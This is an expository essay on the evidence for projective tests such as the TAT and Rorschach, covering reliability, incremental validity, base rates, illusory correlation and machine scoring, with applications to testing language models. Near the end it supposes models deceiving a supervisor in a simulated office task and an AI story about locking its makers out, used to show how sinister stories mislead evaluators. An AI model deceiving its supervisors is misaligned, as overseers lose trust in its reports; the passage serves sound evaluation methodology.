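Some people tell stories full of ambition or violence because they fantasize about such things, not because they are disposed to do them. Psychologists name these people after Walter Mitty, a timid man in a James Thurber short story who daydreams about heroic deeds. Lilienfeld and colleagues describe an opposite "inhibition effect", in which people with a strong disposition keep it out of their stories.

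Both effects may be real, but an examiner who invokes them after learning how somebody behaves can explain any result. If a man tells violent stories and gets into fights, the test was right. If he tells violent stories and is gentle, he satisfies his aggression in fantasy, or he is aggressive underneath but afraid to show it. If he tells gentle stories and gets into fights, he was inhibiting his aggression when he took the test. If both he and his stories are gentle, the test was right again. Since no behavior could show that the test was wrong, none can count as evidence that it works.

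Researchers can avoid this by saying in advance who will inhibit what. For instance, they could predict that people who tell violent stories will fight more, but only if their friends rate them as impulsive. If impulsive people who tell violent stories fight no more than other impulsive people, the prediction has failed.

TAT research has often lacked this discipline. One study looked at 29 boys who had seen lightning kill another boy. Those whose stories showed more psychological defenses, such as denial, had fewer symptoms, and the researchers concluded that the defenses had protected them. But Phebe Cramer, who had developed the scoring scheme, had also argued that people with many disorders use defenses more, so the opposite result would also have fitted her views. Researchers have been similarly flexible about how story scores should relate to questionnaire answers. McClelland treated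 low correlations as evidence for story scores, while the team behind the scheme for moral standards and aggression treated positive correlations as evidence for theirs.

### Would the same person get the same score again?

Two trained scorers usually agree closely about a story, with correlations of .80 to .90. A person's scores are much less consistent from picture to picture and from one test to the next. Internal consistency, which measures how strongly scores on different pictures correlate, rarely exceeded .30 to .40 for the need for achievement. When people retook the test after several weeks, their two scores generally correlated at around .30.

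Proponents report better figures. Schultheiss and Pang pooled published and unpublished studies that used standard conditions, and estimated retest correlations of .60 after a week, .52 after a month and .37 after a year. In *The reliability of a Picture Story Exercise measure of implicit motives*, Schultheiss, Liening and Schad (2008) then had 90 students write about the same eight pictures twice, two weeks apart. They expected correlations between .50 and .60, but found .61 for affiliation, .39 for power and .37 for achievement. At .37, only about 62 in 100 people who score above average the first time will score above average again.

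Some of the instability might come from the instructions. People asked for an imaginative story may feel they should invent a new one the second time. In 1977, Winter and Stewart told some students to write stories as similar as possible to their earlier ones, and others to write different ones. Scores for the need for power correlated at .61 in the first group and .27 in the second. Kraiger, Hakel and Cornelius (1984), in *Exploring Fantasies of TAT Reliability*, tried to replicate this and called the result "only partially successful." According to Lilienfeld and colleagues, the correlation in the replication was .38 for students told to write similar stories, .52 for those told to write different ones, and .02 for those given neither instruction.

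Kraiger and colleagues concluded that asking students for similar stories improved reliability, presumably compared with giving no instruction, but only because the students remembered what they had written. A person who copies an old story gets the same score even if the motive has changed.

Researchers have defended the low internal consistency in several ways. Atkinson, one of McClelland's co-authors, compared motives to appetites and argued that writing about achievement satisfies the need for a while, so the next story contains less achievement imagery. But a large study in 2002 found no sign that imagery in one story made similar imagery less likely in the next. In *Measuring the Reliability of Picture Story Exercises like the TAT*, Gruber and Kreuzpointner (2013) blame the way researchers calculate consistency, and propose comparing the scoring categories instead of the pictures. That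 can show whether goals, obstacles and feelings tend to occur together, but not whether someone who writes about ambition when shown a schoolboy will also do so when shown a trapeze artist.

Schultheiss, Liening and Schad offer a more interesting explanation, that people respond consistently to particular situations. On both testing occasions, one student in their study used a lot of power imagery in stories about a ship's captain and a pair of trapeze artists, but little in stories about a boxer. Across all the students, the pattern of scores over the pictures was modestly stable, with average correlations between .21 and .40. If this explanation is right, a total score depends on which situations the tester happened to include. Schultheiss and Pang report that in one of their studies, stories about the captain, who seems to be arguing with someone in the picture, predicted people's persuasiveness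 better than stories about the trapeze artists did. They recommend pictures reasonably similar to the situation in which the researcher will observe behavior, though they admit that nobody has studied this systematically.

A reliability of .30 allows a validity of up to .55, so low reliability does not rule out the correlations Spangler found. But it makes one person's score a poor basis for a decision about that person.

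### Longer stories and more intelligent writers

The 2008 study also compared typed and handwritten stories. Typed stories were about 36% longer and generally contained more motive imagery. Among students who wrote by hand the first time and typed two weeks later, the average achievement score rose from 5.96 to 7.13 and the average power score from 4.94 to 6.44. These increases reflected longer stories rather than greater ambition. After adjusting for length, the researchers found no significant difference between scores from typed and handwritten stories.

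Length and verbal ability can also create false differences between groups. Drew Westen and colleagues compared stories told by adolescents with borderline personality disorder with those told by other adolescents. Differences on two of three scales were no longer significant when they controlled for both word count and verbal intelligence, but remained significant when they controlled for word count alone. In another study, people who were not patients tended to be rated as more psychologically disturbed if they had larger vocabularies (r = .36).

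Intelligence could also explain part of Spangler's main result. Story scores for achievement tend to correlate moderately with IQ, and more intelligent people tend to earn more. If, hypothetically, story scores and career success each correlated at .40 with IQ, they would correlate at .16 with each other even if ambition made no difference. That is most of the .22 that Spangler found. Spangler did not control for intelligence, and few other studies of achievement stories had done so by 2000. Spangler's structured outcomes included measured intelligence, so some of the evidence that story scores are valid may also be evidence that intelligence confounds the result.

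### The defenders' replies and current research

Woike and McAdams, in *TAT-Based Personality Measures Have Considerable Validity*, accused Lilienfeld and colleagues of writing a slanted review that would lead readers to dismiss projective tests altogether. They listed many behaviors associated with story scores. For example, people with a high need for achievement tend to take moderate risks and succeed in business, while people with a high need for power tend to hold elected office and get into arguments. Their letter didn't report how strong these associations were. In reply, Lilienfeld and colleagues pointed to Spangler's averages of .19 and .22. Hibbard later argued in a longer critique that the review contained errors and omissions, and that correcting them strengthened the evidence for both the Rorschach and the TAT.

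The two sides disagreed less about achievement scores than their tone suggests. Lilienfeld and colleagues had already counted these among the few projective scores with adequate support, and agreed they were promising for research. They objected to using them in clinics, where an examiner has to interpret one patient's score without adequate norms.

Research on implicit motives has continued, mostly outside clinics. The Association for Psychological Science (2026) held a symposium on the subject in Barcelona in May, with talks on psychological health, a new measure of the need for sex, and the use of AI to score stories. *Automatic implicit motive codings are at least as accurate as humans'* (2025) found that AI could match human experts at this scoring.

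Some researchers have dropped the pictures and score political documents instead. *Implicit motives and conflict intensity* (2026) pooled 24 studies comparing documents from conflicts that escalated with documents from conflicts that did not. Earlier research had linked power imagery to more intense conflict, but the evidence linking affiliation imagery to peaceful outcomes was more disputed. Such documents may be a better source than a story about a ship's captain, because a leader writing about a crisis is often describing the situation in which they will have to act.

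## Did projective tests add anything to what was already known?

Psychologists who already had a questionnaire or a case history rarely became more accurate when they also saw Rorschach or TAT results, and sometimes they became less accurate. The main exceptions are Rorschach scores for disordered thinking and a Rorschach scale that predicts how patients will respond to treatment. For most other scores, nobody has checked whether they add anything.

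A valid test can still add nothing to what the psychologist already knows. If a patient's inkblot responses suggest depression, but he already said in the interview that he was depressed, the psychologist has spent two or three hours on the test and learned nothing new. Hunsley and Meyer's *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment* traces the idea of incremental validity to the psychologist Sechrest, who argued in 1963 that a test for practical use should improve on a brief case history, simple biographical facts and a short interview. A probe of an AI model would likewise have to improve on information that is easier to get.

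### Two ways to measure what a test adds

One method is to give clinicians information in stages. They make a diagnosis from a case history, then diagnose again after seeing the test results. The researcher checks whether the second diagnoses are more accurate.

The other method uses a regression, a formula that weights several pieces of information to best predict a criterion. The researcher enters the existing information, adds the test score, and sees how much the prediction improves. R is the correlation between the formula's predictions and the criterion, and R² is the share of the variation in the criterion that the formula explains.

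The order of entry matters, because whatever the old and new information have in common counts in favor of the old. Meyer (2000), in *Incremental Validity of the Rorschach Prognostic Rating Scale*, gives the example of a new depression scale that correlates .40 with the criterion, while an older scale correlates .33. The two scales correlate .85 with each other. The part of the new scale's correlation that the old one does not already cover is:

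(.40 − .33 × .85) / √(1 − .85²) = .23

Squaring this gives the gain in R², about .05, so R rises from .33 to .40. If the two scales had been unrelated, R would have risen to .52. A new test therefore adds most when it is valid and overlaps little with the information already available.

### When more information made judgments worse

In 1975, Wildman and Wildman asked clinical psychologists to decide from test results whether people were psychiatric patients or nurses of similar age and education. Lilienfeld and colleagues report that the psychologists were right 57% of the time with the TAT alone, 88% with the MMPI alone, and 80% with both, so adding the TAT to the MMPI made them less accurate.

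A simple calculation shows how this can happen. If psychologists' errors with one test are unrelated to their errors with the other, the MMPI's answer is right about 85% of the time when the tests disagree, so the best policy is to ignore the TAT. A psychologist who sides with the TAT in only a quarter of these disagreements lowers their overall accuracy from 88% to about 80%.

Garb, Wood and colleagues argue in *Effective Use of Projective Techniques in Clinical Practice* that an invalid score makes psychologists more confident when it happens to match the other evidence, and makes them doubt sound conclusions when it doesn't. Clinicians are often taught to trust a projective result only if other information supports it, but this rule doesn't prevent either mistake.

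Garb and colleagues illustrate the danger with the case of "Dr. B", an older psychologist whose license had been suspended after a period of depression and heavy drinking. A year later, he took a set of tests. His neuropsychological results were normal and his MMPI was essentially normal, but the Rorschach report described severe disturbance, and the licensing board refused to return his license. One of his alarming Rorschach scores was a 4 on a measure of coping resources. That was more than two standard deviations below the average in Exner's norms, but close to the averages of 4.5 to 5 found in two studies of healthy older adults. His lawyer then obtained an affidavit about these problems from one of the paper's authors, and Dr. B got his license back. A single case told by a participant can't show how often this happens, but it does show how a bad result on one test can outweigh normal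 results on others.

In other judgment studies, adding the Rorschach to demographic facts, biographical information or other tests almost never made psychologists more accurate, and in several it made them less accurate. Soskin found in 1954 that adding TAT stories to basic demographic facts did not significantly improve clinicians' personality ratings of normal people. Golden did find an improvement in 1964, but the demographic facts in that study left out whether a person was a psychiatric patient. The stories may have revealed this, allowing clinicians to do well by describing a typical patient. When clinicians already had the MMPI and the Rorschach, the TAT added essentially nothing.

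Defenders reasonably object that many of these studies are old and may not have used Exner's system. Lilienfeld and colleagues agree that the studies are therefore not definitive. In a 1985 study that did use the system, Whitehead had psychologists and advanced graduate students distinguish between groups of patients, such as those with bipolar disorder and those with schizophrenia. They were right 76% of the time with the MMPI, 58% with the Rorschach and 74% with both. The two-point drop is too small to show that adding the Rorschach reduced accuracy, but there is no sign that it helped.

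Judgment studies also can't show whether clinicians fail to improve because the test contains no new information or because they use it badly. A regression can tell these apart, since it gives each score the weight that best fits the data. But as Lilienfeld and colleagues point out, a gain in a regression helps patients only if clinicians follow the formula, and they rarely do.

### Adding a score to a formula

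In 1956, Winch and More used interviews with the members of 25 married couples to predict their scores on 12 of Murray's needs, such as achievement and hostility. Adding TAT scores explained between 0 and 2 percentage points more of the variation, and almost none of these gains were statistically significant. With about 50 people, a gain would have had to be much larger to reach significance.

Exner's Depression Index did about as well in a larger sample. Meyer tested whether it improved on two MMPI depression scales in predicting the diagnoses of 262 patients at a Chicago hospital. Adding the index raised R from .33 to .35 and the variation explained from 11.1% to 12.5% (calculated from unrounded values of R). This gain of 1.4 percentage points was statistically significant, while similar gains in the TAT study were not, mainly because Meyer had five times as many people.

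Meyer objects to judging a test by explained variance, because squaring makes modest correlations look trivial. The same gain corresponds to a correlation of .12 between the diagnosis and the part of the Depression Index that the MMPI scales did not cover. This is a fair way to report the gain, but .12 is still low. Hunsley and Meyer later suggested that .15 to .20 would be a reasonable contribution from the third score in a formula, and Meyer called the index's contribution modest.

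This result also bears on the best theoretical argument for using the Rorschach alongside a questionnaire. Meyer argues that Rorschach and questionnaire scores are both valid on average and hardly correlate with each other, so each should add to the other. He acknowledges that this argument needs supporting data. In the Chicago sample, the Depression Index did overlap very little with the MMPI scales, but it had almost nothing to add because its correlation with depression diagnoses was only .11.

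### The scores that did help

Exner's Schizophrenia Index did much better in the same sample. Adding it to an MMPI scale for bizarre thoughts and experiences raised R for predicting psychotic disorders from .37 to .49, and explained variance from 14% to 24%. The index still improved prediction when Meyer first entered 113 different MMPI scales. The Rorschach results could not have influenced the diagnoses, because clinicians had recorded them before the testing.

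Other researchers found similar gains. In a 1989 study, adding the Thought Disorder Index to a clinical interview significantly improved predictions of later psychotic symptoms. In another, a score for inaccurate perception improved on interview ratings of delusions as a predictor of how poorly patients screened out irrelevant stimuli in a laboratory task. These scores probably add something because they are samples of disordered thinking, which people may not notice in themselves and so can't report on a questionnaire. In 2000, however, Lilienfeld and colleagues considered the findings tentative because independent researchers had not yet replicated them.

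Independent teams had replicated the results for the Rorschach Prognostic Rating Scale, which combines scores for movement, color, shading, accuracy of form and organization of thought. Meyer compared it with an MMPI scale also designed to predict how patients would respond to therapy. The Rorschach scale correlated .40 with the outcome, and the MMPI scale correlated about zero. The .40 excludes one study with doubtful scoring, and including it lowers the figure to .32. Across nine other comparisons, with 358 people, the Rorschach scale still correlated .36 with the outcome after Meyer allowed for intelligence. Several studies had not reported how the scale related to intelligence, so Meyer estimated this, but much higher estimates hardly changed the result.

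These are the best figures for any projective score in this literature, but the data were already at least 20 years old when Meyer analyzed them. Lilienfeld and colleagues note that many of the studies were poor and that the scale relies on scoring rules few people still use. The comparison was also easy, since any valid test would improve on a questionnaire that predicts nothing. It would be more informative to know whether the scale improves on a therapist's own forecast after the first few sessions.

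In 2005 the Society for Personality Assessment said that the Rorschach provides information psychologists can't get from other tests or interviews. That is true of a few scores. The society also said that incremental validity is understudied throughout psychology and medicine. A 1984 review by Garb supports this, having found only 32 suitable studies across interviews, biographical data, personality tests and neuropsychological tests.

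### Why a test that works in a study can fail in practice

Even a test that adds information can lead to worse decisions than using no test at all. In 1997, Archer and Krishnamurthy checked how well MMPI and Rorschach scores identified depression among adolescents in psychiatric hospitals. *Coming to Grips With Negative Evidence for the Comprehensive System* (Wood, Lilienfeld and colleagues, 2001) gives the corrected results. At the usual cutoffs, two MMPI depression scales each classified 68% of patients correctly, and the Rorschach's Depression Index, developed by Exner, classified 58% correctly. Adding Rorschach scores to the MMPI did not significantly improve its accuracy.

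The base rate of depression is a better baseline for these figures than the one Wood and colleagues use, the 50% expected from a coin flip. The published error rates imply that about 37% of the patients were depressed, so a psychologist who never diagnosed depression would have been right about 63% of the time. That is better than the Depression Index and only slightly worse than the MMPI. Meehl and Rosen (1955) had proposed decades earlier, in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, that a test should produce more correct decisions than the base rate alone.

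This standard is harder to meet when the condition is rarer. Suppose 1,000 people take a test with the same error rates as the shop's test for thieves. It flags 80% of the people who have the condition (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of those who don't (its specificity).

| | Half have the condition | 5% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 500 | 50 |
| Correct alarms | 400 | 40 |
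| False alarms | 100 | 190 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 80% | 17% |
| Correlation between alarm and condition | .60 | .31 |

If 5% of 1,000 people have the condition, the test flags 230 people, of whom only 40 have it. The test still classifies 80% of people correctly, but calling everyone healthy would be right 95% of the time. For half of the flagged people to have the condition, the test would have to correctly identify about 96% of healthy people instead of 80%.

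Such a test can still be useful for deciding whom to examine more closely, but a positive result does not establish that a person has the condition. It raises the chance from 5% to 17%, while a negative result lowers it to about 1%.

Known-groups studies encourage this mistake because they usually compare groups of about equal size, as in the middle column of the table. The researcher starts with people whose condition is known and looks at their scores, while a clinician starts with a score and must work out whether the person has the condition. Lilienfeld and colleagues warn that even if such a study correctly shows that a score is related to a disorder, the score may be almost useless for detecting it in practice.

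Anyone who knows the real base rate can correct for unequal numbers, as the table does. But the people in the study may also differ from those the test is meant for, and the base rate can't correct for that. Some Rorschach researchers recommended comparing prisoners with very high and very low scores for psychopathy, although an examiner in a real prison also has to assess the people in between. Wood and colleagues objected that leaving out this middle group makes a weak relationship look strong, and Meyer, who disagreed with them on much else, accepted the general point.

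Choosing an unusually healthy comparison group has a similar effect. Garb and colleagues found that the few Rorschach and drawing signs of child sexual abuse that had been replicated came from comparisons with children who were not seeing a mental health professional. Abused children may differ from these children simply because they are distressed. A sign of distress doesn't help a psychologist at a clinic, who has to distinguish abused children from other distressed children.

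## How much of a result comes from the examiner and the scorer?

About half of the scores in Exner's Rorschach system show close enough agreement between two trained scorers to support decisions about one person. The rest depend noticeably on who does the scoring. Close agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because psychologists have often agreed on links between signs and symptoms that did not exist. Language models can now score some inkblot answers and picture stories roughly as consistently as trained people, but they can also reproduce people's mistakes.

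### How well Rorschach scorers agree

Exner maintained that agreement between scorers was above .85 throughout the system, and psychologists accepted this for many years. In 2000, Acklin and three colleagues had two graduate students score the same records, 20 from a clinical sample and 20 from a nonclinical one. Both students had advanced training and at least three years' experience with the system. Lilienfeld and colleagues report that the median agreement across about 95 scores was in the low .80s, but agreement was below .85 for about half of the scores and around .20 for the lowest.

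These figures are intraclass correlations, which estimate how much of the variation in a score comes from differences between the people tested rather than from the scorers. Agreement on the Schizophrenia Index was only .45 in one sample and .56 in the other, so about half of the variation came from scorer disagreement. That is surprising for one of the best-supported scores in the system, but an agreement of .45 still allows a validity of up to .67. With 20 records, the true agreement could also be anywhere from near zero to about .7. Better scoring might make the index more valid than the published studies suggest.

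Acklin's team considered scorer reliability above .60 acceptable. Lilienfeld and colleagues replied that .60 may be enough for comparing groups, where scorers' errors partly average out, but not for deciding about one patient. The subtests of the standard adult intelligence test all reach at least .90. Meyer had reported a median of .89 for the Rorschach, but that analysis pooled several scores into segments, and a segment can look reliable when some of its scores are not. Nobody knew how well clinicians agreed outside research studies.

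### Agreement on something false

Scorers can apply a rule identically even if the rule measures nothing useful. Scorers agreed perfectly on the TAT score for how far ahead a storyteller looks, but the score did not correlate with other measures of the same thing.

In that case the scorers were only counting. Agreement is more misleading when judges are interpreting, as graphologists do when they infer personality from handwriting, because the judges may all hold the same false belief. *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference* (King and Koehler, 2000) cites a review of more than 200 studies in which judges who measured features such as slant agreed at .85. When interpreting the writing, graphologists agreed at .42 and people with no training at .30. Yet when all the writers had copied the same text, the interpretations correlated with their personalities at .12 at most.

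Untrained people can agree about handwriting because they share assumptions about it. In one study they consistently took untidy writing as a sign of depression, which it wasn't. In another, writers knew how to change their handwriting to seem more methodical or more original. Graphologists and laypeople both predicted job performance modestly well when the writing was autobiographical, but not at all when every applicant had copied the same passage. They were probably relying on what the applicants said about themselves.

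### How judges find links that are not there

In 1967, the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman investigated where such beliefs come from. They used the Draw-a-Person test, in which someone draws human figures and a clinician interprets them. According to *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015), the Chapmans first asked clinicians which features of a drawing went with which characteristics of the person who drew it. 91% linked unusual eyes to suspiciousness, and 82% linked a large head to intelligence. Many studies had already looked for such links and failed to find them.

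The Chapmans then showed students a set of drawings. Each came with two statements about the person who had supposedly drawn it, for example that he was suspicious of other people or worried about his manliness. The Chapmans had assigned the statements at random, so no feature of the drawings went with any statement. When asked what patterns they had noticed, the students reported the same ones as the clinicians. They said that suspicious people drew unusual eyes and that people worried about their manliness drew broad shoulders.

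A second experiment, in 1969, used the Rorschach. Psychiatrists then classed homosexuality as a disorder, and most clinicians said that gay men gave certain answers, such as seeing feminine clothing or genitals. Students who looked at Rorschach answers paired with personality statements reported the same pattern, although the Chapmans had again made sure that the materials didn't contain it.

The students may have seen no pattern and guessed because the question seemed to call for an answer, so King and Koehler gave people real patterns to find. They gave 58 students each a booklet of 40 handwriting samples paired with invented personality profiles. Large handwriting went almost perfectly with egotism in some booklets, as graphologists claim, and with modesty in others. The students mostly noticed which way the pattern ran, but they rated its strength at 2.03 when it matched the graphologists'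 claim and only 0.45 when it contradicted that claim.

Students got the direction wrong for writing speed, reporting that fast writers were impulsive even when fast writing was almost perfectly correlated with caution. King and Koehler suggest that this happened because "fast" and "impulsive" are especially close in meaning, and because speed was the hardest feature to judge from the page, which left more room for interpretation.

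Watts and colleagues explain the general error with a four-cell table. To know whether a sign goes with a symptom, a clinician has to count the people who have both, only the sign, only the symptom, and neither. But people mostly remember the cases in which both occur.

Counting all four groups is necessary, but it may not be enough. In 1994 a therapist named Drachnik, who had noticed a lot of protruding tongues in drawings by sexually abused children, went back through 15 years of drawings. Tongues appeared in drawings by 14 of 43 abused children and 2 of 194 other clients. Drachnik wondered whether the children were unconsciously telling the therapist about the abuse or warding off more of it. But two other studies, which compared abused children with other children at mental health clinics, found almost no difference. Drachnik had counted all four groups, but had used the same drawings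 that suggested the idea and had expected to find tongues while counting.

### Experience, and the trouble with drawing badly

Training does not necessarily make people less prone to this error. In 1976, Dowling and Graham ran a similar experiment with the MMPI, using ten statements about behavior that had no connection to any particular scale. Undergraduates saw a false connection for six of the statements, while graduate students who had taken a course on the MMPI saw one for nine.

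Experience didn't reliably help with drawings either. In a 1975 study, Levenberg asked judges to tell normal from abnormal children by their drawings of their families. Guessing would have been right half the time.

| Judges | Correct |
|---|---|
| Psychologists with doctorates | 72% |
| Trainee psychologists | 61% |
| Hospital secretaries | 61% |
| An expert who had written two books on the test | 47% |

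The differences between the first three groups were not statistically significant, and one expert's bad result is weak evidence about experts in general. The judges could also read what the children had said about their pictures, which may have helped even the secretaries. But Stricker found in 1967 that clinicians experienced with figure drawings were significantly less accurate than graduate students at distinguishing normal from abnormal people.

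When Smith and Dumont recorded psychologists interpreting a drawing, 20 of the 22 who drew conclusions from it relied at least partly on single signs. One took broad shoulders to mean that the man felt he was carrying a heavy load. This finding conflicts with the claim by supporters of drawing tests that competent clinicians form an overall impression and don't rely on single signs such as large eyes. Overall ratings have done somewhat better than single signs in research, though not consistently.

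Judges also confused lack of skill with illness. In 1958, Feldman and Hunt asked art teachers which parts of the body were hardest to draw, and asked clinicians to rate how well adjusted 65 students seemed from their drawings. Clinicians tended to see worse adjustment in the parts that were harder to draw (r = -.53). In a 1975 study by Cressen, psychologists did no better than chance at picking out drawings by people with schizophrenia. They tended to diagnose schizophrenia when a drawing was bad, although drawing quality had little to do with the actual diagnoses. Their accuracy improved somewhat when Cressen held quality constant.

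A weak language model may be at a similar disadvantage. If it loses track of its characters halfway through a story, a reader looking for signs of disturbance could easily find them.

### How the examiner affects the answers

The examiner also influences what there is to score. Suppose a man says an inkblot looks like a butterfly and, when asked why, mentions its shape. An examiner who asks nothing more records an ordinary answer, but one who asks another question may learn that a wing is torn. The answer then counts as "morbid content", a score that covers damaged or unhappy objects and that examiners associate with depression. Both examiners could agree perfectly with a second scorer who reads their notes, so scorer agreement doesn't detect this problem.

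Small changes in instructions can also affect results, as Kraiger and colleagues found when they told some students to repeat their earlier stories and others to write different ones. R-PAS reduces one such influence with fixed rules on how many answers the examiner asks for.

With a language model, the prompt and the software settings take the examiner's place. A tester can give every model exactly the same words, with no encouraging nod or impatient look. This makes the test fair between models, but a result obtained with one wording may still not hold for another.

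### Reading meaning into a model's story

If a user asks a chatbot for a story about an AI, and the AI in the story locks its makers out of their laboratory, a reader may well take this as a hint of what the chatbot would like to do. This inference is much like the one from staring eyes to suspicion, because a sinister story and a sinister intention sound as if they belong together. Readers are also more likely to share such a story than one in which the AI helps people.

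A tester needs all four counts to find out whether the stories mean anything. For example, 40 models might each write a story and later do a simulated office job in which they could deceive a supervisor.

| | Deceived the supervisor | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Sinister story | 6 | 14 |
| Harmless story | 6 | 14 |

30% of the models deceived the supervisor whether or not the story they wrote was sinister, so the stories did not help predict deception. Six models wrote a sinister story and then deceived the supervisor, and an article that described only those six would be disturbing but misleading.

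The person who reads the stories should also not know which models later deceived anyone, because that knowledge may lead them to see menace even in a story about a harvest.

### Language models as scorers

Scoring thousands of stories by hand is impractical, so researchers increasingly use LLM judges. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Coders in Psychological Assessment*, Pimentel and Meyer (2026) tested one on the morbid content score, using the scoring rules from R-PAS, which Meyer helped design.

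They began with 60 Rorschach answers, half of which human assessors had marked as morbid, and gave several models the same instructions. The models' agreement with the assessors, measured by kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from .42 for GPT-4.1 Nano to .72 for GPT-4.1. They chose the cheaper GPT-4.1 Mini and revised the instructions to correct its mistakes. An early version marked any fire or explosion as morbid, so they specified that something had to be damaged. They also had to explain that blood counts only if it implies an injury, and that a plague mask is morbid but a COVID mask isn't.

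After fixing the wording, they ran the model three times on 2,176 new answers from 84 patients. It matched the assessors on about 95% of answers, but a scorer who never marked anything as morbid would have matched them on about 91%. The model marked roughly 80% of the answers that the assessors had marked as morbid, and about 70% of its own marks agreed with theirs. Its kappa was .72 to .74, compared with .81 for students and .90 for experienced scorers in earlier research.

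The totals for each patient were much closer, with an agreement of .94 to .95, about as high as between human experts. Mistakes on single answers partly cancel out in a total, and the patients differed widely in how many morbid answers they gave. This result is more useful because examiners interpret the totals. A tester checking whether a single story contains a threat can't rely on errors canceling out.

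The model's three runs agreed with one another even more closely, at .97 to .99, but they are more like one scorer reading the same record three times than like three independent scorers. If the model applies the wrong criterion for what counts as morbid, it will probably make the same mistake each time.

Pimentel and Meyer also compared the scores with MMPI self-report scales for depression, anxiety and similar distress. The model's totals correlated with these scales at .59 to .71, and the assessors' totals at .54 to .65. The model's totals therefore preserved whatever the human scores measure. Rorschach scores usually barely correlate with self-report. These correlations are much higher because the researchers deliberately chose patients who had responded in a similar style to both tests.

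The provider's content filter at first blocked several dozen answers as inappropriate. Pimentel and Meyer got the filter turned off, but three of the 2,176 answers, which had extreme content or apparent personal details, still never went through. Losing three answers hardly matters here, but filtering would be a worse problem in a search for dangerous dispositions. If a filter removed the most violent stories from a study of violent stories, the most aggressive model could end up with the mildest score.

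This study used only answers written by people, so it did not test how a model scores other models' writing. When developers use LLM judges to compare chatbots, the judges tend to rate longer answers higher and to favor text written by themselves or by closely related models, and developers often have to correct for this. Both biases could also affect ratings of aggression or emotional maturity. Testers can check for the length bias by having the judge score shortened versions of the same stories, and for favoritism by comparing judges from different companies with human readers.

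The scoring scheme also determines how much a judge's own associations can affect the score. Dzega and colleagues had models rate other models' TAT stories using a version of a clinical scale that replaces a detailed coding manual with overall ratings. An overall rating of how a character handles aggression leaves far more to interpretation than a specific rule, such as one about torn wings. GenPT has the same problem because it also uses language models to interpret responses. A model trained on the old drawing manuals and on many novels with shifty-eyed villains has probably learned the associations that misled the Chapmans' students, so several such judges could agree closely and all be wrong.

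### What machine scoring of motive stories can fix

Automated scoring is best developed for the needs for achievement, power and affiliation in stories people tell about pictures, where researchers have large collections that experts have already scored by published rules. *Automatic implicit motive codings are at least as accurate as humans'* reports on models trained on 85,028 sentences. On stories not used in training, the models' total scores for each person agreed with human scores at .85 for achievement, .87 for power and .89 for affiliation.

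When the models and the original human scorers strongly disagreed about a sentence, the team asked three new people to score it. They agreed with the models 85% of the time, so many of the models' apparent errors were probably mistakes by the original scorers. The models also reproduced the results of two classic experiments in which researchers had aroused people's motives before having them write.

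Other teams have had similar success. Ring (2026), in *Motivational Computing*, describes a model trained on more than 350,000 sentences, most of them supplied by researchers who had used the Picture Story Exercise. *Automatically Coding Implicit Motives in Picture Story Exercises* reports accuracy comparable to that of expert scorers, including on translated stories.

These systems cut scoring time by over 99%, which makes much larger studies possible. They also let different laboratories apply exactly the same scoring, and when they do, differences between their results can't be due to differences between scorers.

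Machine scoring improves prediction only slightly, because human scorers already agreed quite well about these stories. In Spangler's analysis, achievement scores correlated at .22 with outcomes such as income. If agreement between human scorers is about .86, a machine that removed all of their random error would raise that correlation to only about .24. The larger source of error, which better scoring can't remove, is that people write different stories on different days.

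Even if scoring software works on human stories, it may not work on stories by language models. If a chatbot writes about a girl determined to win a race, the software may correctly report a lot of achievement imagery, but the human studies can't show whether that imagery predicts anything about how the chatbot behaves.

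## Were the tests fair across cultures, and what norms could apply to a model?

The best study of the Rorschach and ethnicity found no sign that Rorschach scores were less valid for Black patients than for white patients, but it covered one hospital and only some of the scores. Exner's norms fit many minority and foreign groups badly, as well as ordinary Californians. Language models pose a harder problem because they have no established reference population, and the language of a prompt can change both the stories they write and the moral judgments they give.

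### Three questions about fairness

People who call a test biased may mean several things. Suppose the shop recruits in a fishing port and a farming town, and scores applicants' stories for signs of theft.

| Question | A possible answer in the shop |
|---|---|
| Do the groups score differently? | Applicants from the port have higher average scores |
| Does the score predict equally well in each group? | In the farming town, high scorers steal more than low scorers, but in the port they don't |
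| Does the score mean the same thing in each group? | People in the port grow up with tales of smugglers, so even honest applicants tell them |

A difference in average scores between groups doesn't prove bias, because the groups may really differ. Meyer (2002), in *Exploring Possible Ethnic Differences and Bias in the Rorschach Comprehensive System*, gives the example of a blood test for sickle cell anemia, which would be useless if it did not find more cases among people of African descent.

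Unequal prediction comes in two forms. In slope bias, the score correlates with the outcome more strongly in one group than in the other. In intercept bias, the same score corresponds to different average outcomes in the two groups. For example, a score of 12 might mean a 5% chance of theft in the port and 15% in the farming town, even if higher scores mean more theft in both places.

Psychologists say a test has measurement invariance when its scores mean the same thing across groups. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for tests made specifically for AI, treats this as a precondition for comparing populations. If a shop tests job applicants for honesty, two equally honest applicants should get the same score on average, wherever they grew up. If folklore in a port town adds three points to the score of everyone from there, the shop can't use the scores to compare them with applicants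 from another town.

### The Rorschach and ethnicity

Critics of Exner's system mostly pointed to groups whose scores differed from its norms. Lilienfeld and colleagues cite a 1983 study in which Black inner-city children differed from the norms of the time on 5 of 10 scores, and a 1996 study in which Alaska Native prisoners differed on two-thirds of scores. The scores of 101 Mexican college students also differed from the norms in many respects. Lilienfeld and colleagues concluded that using the system with American minorities or people from other countries could be highly problematic, but acknowledged that the faulty norms made these comparisons hard to interpret.

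A better comparison tests both groups in the same setting. The Alaskan researchers tested 22 non-native prisoners as well as the 47 Alaska Natives. Meyer points out that they had predicted 16 differences between the groups and found only 3, though with so few prisoners they could easily have missed some.

Meyer then analyzed the records of 432 patients at a Chicago hospital, of whom 242 were white and 157 were Black. At first, 22% of the 188 Rorschach scores differed significantly between these two groups. But the Black patients had less education on average and were more often inpatients. When Meyer matched 120 Black patients with 120 white patients on education, inpatient status, sex, marital status and age, none of the differences remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

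Meyer also checked 17 pairs of scores and criteria for slope bias and found none after the same kind of correction. The Schizophrenia Index, for example, correlated with a diagnosis of psychotic disorder at .35 among white patients and .33 among Black patients.

Four scores that predict psychotic disorders had different intercepts for Black and white patients. At the same score, Black patients were more likely than white patients to have a psychotic diagnosis, so a formula based on white patients would have underestimated psychosis among Black patients. MMPI scales showed the same pattern.

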